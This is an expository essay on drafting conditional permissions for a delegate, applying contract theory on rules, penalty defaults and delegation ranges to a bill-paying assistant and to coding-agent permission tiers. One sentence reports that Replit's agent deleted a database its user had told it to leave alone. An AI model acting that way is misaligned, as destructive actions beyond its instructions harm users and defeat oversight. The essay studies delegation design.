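| 0.5% to 3.5% | Refuse | Ask |
| Above 3.5% | Refuse | Refuse |

The right-hand column has the three permission tiers of a coding agent. In the middle column, asking is never the best choice, whatever the chance of harm. A firm that sends every doubtful action to a weak reviewer would do better to sort them into those it allows and those it refuses.

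A strong reviewer also makes it safer to guess *p*. Few authors know *p* to within a factor of ten, but with a strong reviewer, asking is the best default for any *p* from 0.11% to 3.5%, a factor of about thirty. With a weak reviewer, an author who estimates *p* at 0.3% when it is really 1% chooses the wrong default.

### When refusing does harm, or nobody answers

Refusing is worth 0 only if holding back costs nothing. If it leads to a $15 late fee, for example, refusing is worth −$15. Asking even the weak reviewer, at about −$9.40, is then the best of the three options, and acting is second. Asking becomes better than refusing once refusing costs more than about $9.40. The loss from refusing is usually well above that for a margin call or a patient who is getting worse.

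The reviewer may also fail to answer. If this happens one time in five and silence counts as a refusal, asking the stronger reviewer is worth $4.16 instead of $5.70. If silence counts as consent, asking is worth only $2.14, because a fifth of the commands run with no check. In general, if no answer comes, the delegate should act or refuse, whichever would be better if there were nobody to ask. In the first example that means refusing, and with the $15 late fee it means acting. This changes if someone else can cause the silence, as when a fraudster who knows that no answer means yes sends his invoice while the owner is on her plane.

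The formula also makes asking look better than it is by leaving out wrongful refusals and fatigue. A reviewer who wrongly refuses a tenth of harmless commands loses another 99 cents of benefit per request. Fatigue is more serious, because *q* falls as people get tired. The Anthropic testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% late in one. At those rates, asking prevents $3.40 of harm per request at first but only $1.00 later, which is less than its $2 cost. Each extra question therefore makes later answers less reliable, and a formula applied to one request at a time doesn't include this effect.

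### Writing rules for cases that recur

A default covers the cases the author leaves out, but she still has to decide how many to leave out. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats part of this decision as a choice about when to work out the answer. With a rule, the author works it out before anyone acts. With a standard, the delegate works it out at the time, and whoever judges the decision afterwards works it out again. Rules therefore usually take more work to write than standards but less to use.

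A rule is worth writing if the case will come up often enough. Suppose the small firm starts to receive bills in euros. The owner could spend an hour working out a rule for them, after which each bill would take the assistant two minutes. Or she could spend five minutes writing a standard, such as "pay foreign bills if the amount looks reasonable". The assistant would then need fifteen minutes for each bill, and she would need five to check his decision. For three bills, the rule takes 66 minutes in total and the standard takes 65. For four or more, the rule takes less time.

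The count of how often a case comes up should include everyone who will use the rule. A pilot may never have a radio failure in a whole career, but the American lost-radio rule covers every pilot who flies on instruments in the country, so it was worth working out once. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. Under a standard, much of what the law requires is decided only after they have acted.

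He also separates this choice from the choice of how much detail to include. When critics complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, they are frequently describing crude rules. "Under $500" is crude because it ignores who the supplier is and what the bill is for. A rule with five conditions would fit better, and the owner could still write it in advance.

The comparison assumes that an author can, with some effort, reach in advance the answer that a judge would reach later, which is doubtful for events nobody has thought of. Counting how often a case recurs can also mislead when the case is rare, the stakes are very high and there is no time to think. The Tupolev crew over Überlingen, for example, had 36 seconds after TCAS contradicted the controller. Kaplow's approach can accommodate such a case if the burden of working out the answer in the cockpit includes the expected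 harm from getting it wrong. But then the rule is worth writing because of the stakes, even if it is rarely used.

### What a condition costs

Every condition takes effort to write, so even a careful author will leave some out. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) distinguishes two results. A contract leaves discretion when it doesn't specify behaviour in enough detail, and it is rigid when its duties don't vary enough with circumstances. The owner's note leaves discretion over whether to pay by cheque or bank transfer. Its third rule is rigid because it forbids paying an unknown plumber even when a pipe has burst.

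Battigalli and Maggi's companion paper, *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (2000), has a model simple enough to work by hand. An airport wants a guard to search a passenger's bag if and only if the bag is red. Each action or circumstance described in the contract costs one unit, so "search every bag" costs one, "search red bags only" costs two, and a blank contract costs nothing. The guard always prefers the opposite of what the airport wants, so if the contract is blank he gets every bag wrong. A court can verify everything that happens, and nobody disputes what "red" means.

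Suppose each unit costs $2 and the airport writes the contract before it sees any bags. The table uses invented figures to show what each contract is worth after writing costs. The first column gives the value of handling every bag correctly, after paying the guard for the effort.

| Value of getting every bag right | Share of bags that are red | Say nothing | "Search every bag" | "Search red bags only" |
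|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | $0 | $3 | **$6** |
| $10 | 90% | $0 | **$7** | $6 |
| $1.50 | 90% | **$0** | −$0.65 | −$2.50 |

A condition is best in the first row, a rigid rule in the second and discretion in the third. If there is already a rule to search every bag, adding "red" is worthwhile when the value multiplied by the share of exceptions is more than the cost of the extra description. That product is $5 in the first row and only $1 in the second.

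In the companion paper, the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and the airport can look at the bag before it writes anything. It could keep the rule "search every bag" and write an exception whenever a blue one arrives. Adding the condition costs an extra $2 once, while each exception costs $2, so from the second blue bag on, the condition would have been cheaper (ignoring interest). This is roughly why Battigalli and Maggi find that a contract written once and for all is best when the relationship lasts and circumstances vary a lot. Exceptions also require a principal who is available to write them. The owner can't add one from her plane, so she has another reason to write the condition in advance.

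The model's guard is unusually hostile. Battigalli and Maggi call this assumption convenient and say their main results don't depend on it, but it greatly affects how long a note should be. If the guard would handle 80% of the bags correctly without instructions, writing none would be worth $8 in the first two rows, more than either contract. An author can therefore write less for a delegate who has shown good judgement.

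A more basic problem with counting phrases is that it leaves out the effort of thinking of contingencies, designing terms for them and seeing what those terms imply, which is the effort Tirole (2008) emphasizes in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*. The owner could have added "not already paid" to her first rule in three words, but the duplicate bill hadn't occurred to her. A model that counts phrases will therefore explain fairly well why people leave out small details they know about, but much less well why they leave out the case that later causes trouble.

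### Defaults that make someone speak up

*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, argues that the obvious default, the one most people would have wanted, is sometimes worse than one they would not have wanted. Ayres and Gertner named the second kind a "penalty default" and saw it as a way to make someone with useful information disclose it. The hammer clauses in American waste law are a severe example.

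One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stopped when its crankshaft broke, and the carrier taking the shaft away delivered it late. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because he could not have foreseen them from what he knew.

An invented example shows why this can be a good default. Suppose a carrier has 100 customers. Ninety would lose $100 from a late delivery and ten would lose $2,000, but the carrier can't tell which are which. If he has to pay for every loss, his average liability for a late parcel is $290, and he prices all parcels accordingly. The ten customers with valuable parcels gain by keeping quiet, because the other ninety pay part of their costs. If he owes only the ordinary $100, those ten have to tell him about their larger losses and pay for more protection. He can then put their parcels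 on the faster coach.

The argument assumes that one side has information the other lacks and may gain by hiding it. It also assumes that this side knows the default and can easily avoid it. These conditions often hold between a principal and a delegate. If Dallaire's draft rules had taken effect automatically after thirty days, UN headquarters would have faced a penalty default that it could have avoided by sending one message. The owner could set a penalty default for new suppliers by having the assistant hold their bills until they confirm their bank details by phone.

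But the penalty may fall on someone who can't do anything about it, like the neighbours of a café that gets its licence because the council was slow. A supplier who has never heard of the phone rule waits for the money. Before using such a default, an author should check who would suffer from it and whether that person has been told about it.

### A range for the delegate to choose from

Sometimes the delegate knows much more than the principal, and a detailed rule would waste that knowledge. Bengt Holmström set out this problem in his 1977 thesis and a 1984 paper. The principal can't see what the delegate sees and can't pay him according to what he chooses, so she can only decide which choices to leave open to him.

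Suppose the owner lets the assistant buy computer equipment. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the assistant knows it. He likes new equipment, so he always wants to spend $200 more than the right amount. The owner dislikes large errors disproportionately, so we measure each policy by its root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives them extra weight.

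| What the owner allows | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Exactly $500, whatever he says | $289 |
| Any amount he likes | $200 |
| Any amount up to $800 | $171 |

The best limit is $800. He reaches it whenever the right amount is more than $600, and in those cases the right amount averages $800. If he wanted to overspend by $400, the best limit would fall to $600. If he wanted to overspend by $500 or more, it would be $500. He would always spend up to that limit, so the owner might as well set the amount herself.

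In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study more generally which choices a principal should allow a delegate who is informed but biased. They show that a single unbroken range is best if the two sides' preferences are similar enough. Otherwise, a range with gaps may be better. For example, the owner could allow $300 or $800 but nothing in between, so that the delegate can't add a little to every purchase.

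To set the limit well, the owner has to know how biased the assistant is. If he really wants to overspend by $600, the $800 limit produces a typical error of $383, which is larger than the error from fixing the sum at $500. She might learn an assistant's bias after a few months. A software agent's bias is harder to learn, because its errors don't all go in one direction and it may behave well for months before it meets an unfamiliar case. The theory also assumes that the delegate can't choose anything outside the permitted range. Replit's agent could delete a database that its user had told it to leave alone, because the instruction didn't limit what the agent was able to do.

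### Drafting the note again

These models suggest a practical order for drafting a conditional permission.

1. List the properties that matter. For each one, estimate how often it will change the answer and how much a wrong answer would cost. Write a rule for a case that is frequent or very costly, and leave a range or a standard for the rest if the delegate knows more than you do.
2. Check the table of yes and no combinations for gaps and conflicts. Keep a property only if at least one row would have a different answer without it.
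3. Rank the rules, including those that don't seem to conflict. The ranking is for conflicts you haven't noticed.
4. Set a default for each kind of silence, comparing the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of wrongly holding back.
5. Add an expiry date, and state what happens on the day after it.
6. Keep a record of the cases that no rule matched, and review it on a fixed date.

The owner's new note might read:

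1. Do not pay a bill that we have already paid.
2. Do not pay a supplier who is not on the list of 1 October, or into an account that is not on it. If in doubt, treat the supplier as unknown.
3. Pay any other bill under $500, unless it would bring the total you have paid without asking above $3,000 in any seven days in a row.
4. For all other bills from suppliers on the list, message me the amount and the account. If I have not answered by noon the next working day, ring my partner. If you cannot get her by five, do not pay, and tell the supplier why.
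5. If no rule fits, or the bank's website is down, do not pay. Make a note of it and leave it for me.
6. If two rules disagree, follow the one with the lower number.
7. This note ends on 31 December. After that, ask me about every bill, as in rule 4.

The table now has four properties: whether the firm has already paid the bill, whether the supplier is on the list, whether the sum is under $500 and whether it fits within the weekly limit. They give 16 rows. The first rule settles eight and the second settles four more. The assistant pays in one of the remaining four and asks in the other three. Seven short rules are enough because one rule can cover many rows.

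The rules no longer need separate cases for whether the owner is reachable. The assistant messages her either way and takes the default action if she doesn't reply by the deadline, so the rules cover the printer's $900 bill even while she is on a plane.

The note has a separate default for each kind of silence:

| What is missing | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A rule that fits | Holds the bill and records it |
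| An answer from the owner | Rings her partner, then holds the bill |
| A way to tell whether the supplier is known | Treats the supplier as unknown |
| A current note, after 31 December | Asks about every bill |

All four default to not paying if nobody answers, because most suppliers can wait a few days. The owner should make an exception for the electricity company if it is about to cut off the supply. Missing that payment could close the office, while paying it by mistake would probably mean nothing worse than having to get a refund.

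The monthly review lets the owner start with a short note and add to it. *Costly Contracting in a Long-Term Relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2003) lists this approach, called "enrichment", among the ways to manage a long relationship. The parties begin with a fixed clause and later replace it with a conditional one. If October's record shows four parking fines and one customs charge, the owner should probably write a rule for the fines and decide the customs charge herself.

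The record is seriously limited because it contains only the cases that no rule matched. The duplicate bill would never have appeared in it, because rule 1 of the old note matched and the assistant paid. She should also check some of the payments that went through normally. If she checks 30 at random and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad payments could still be as high as about 10%, so she should keep checking a few every month.
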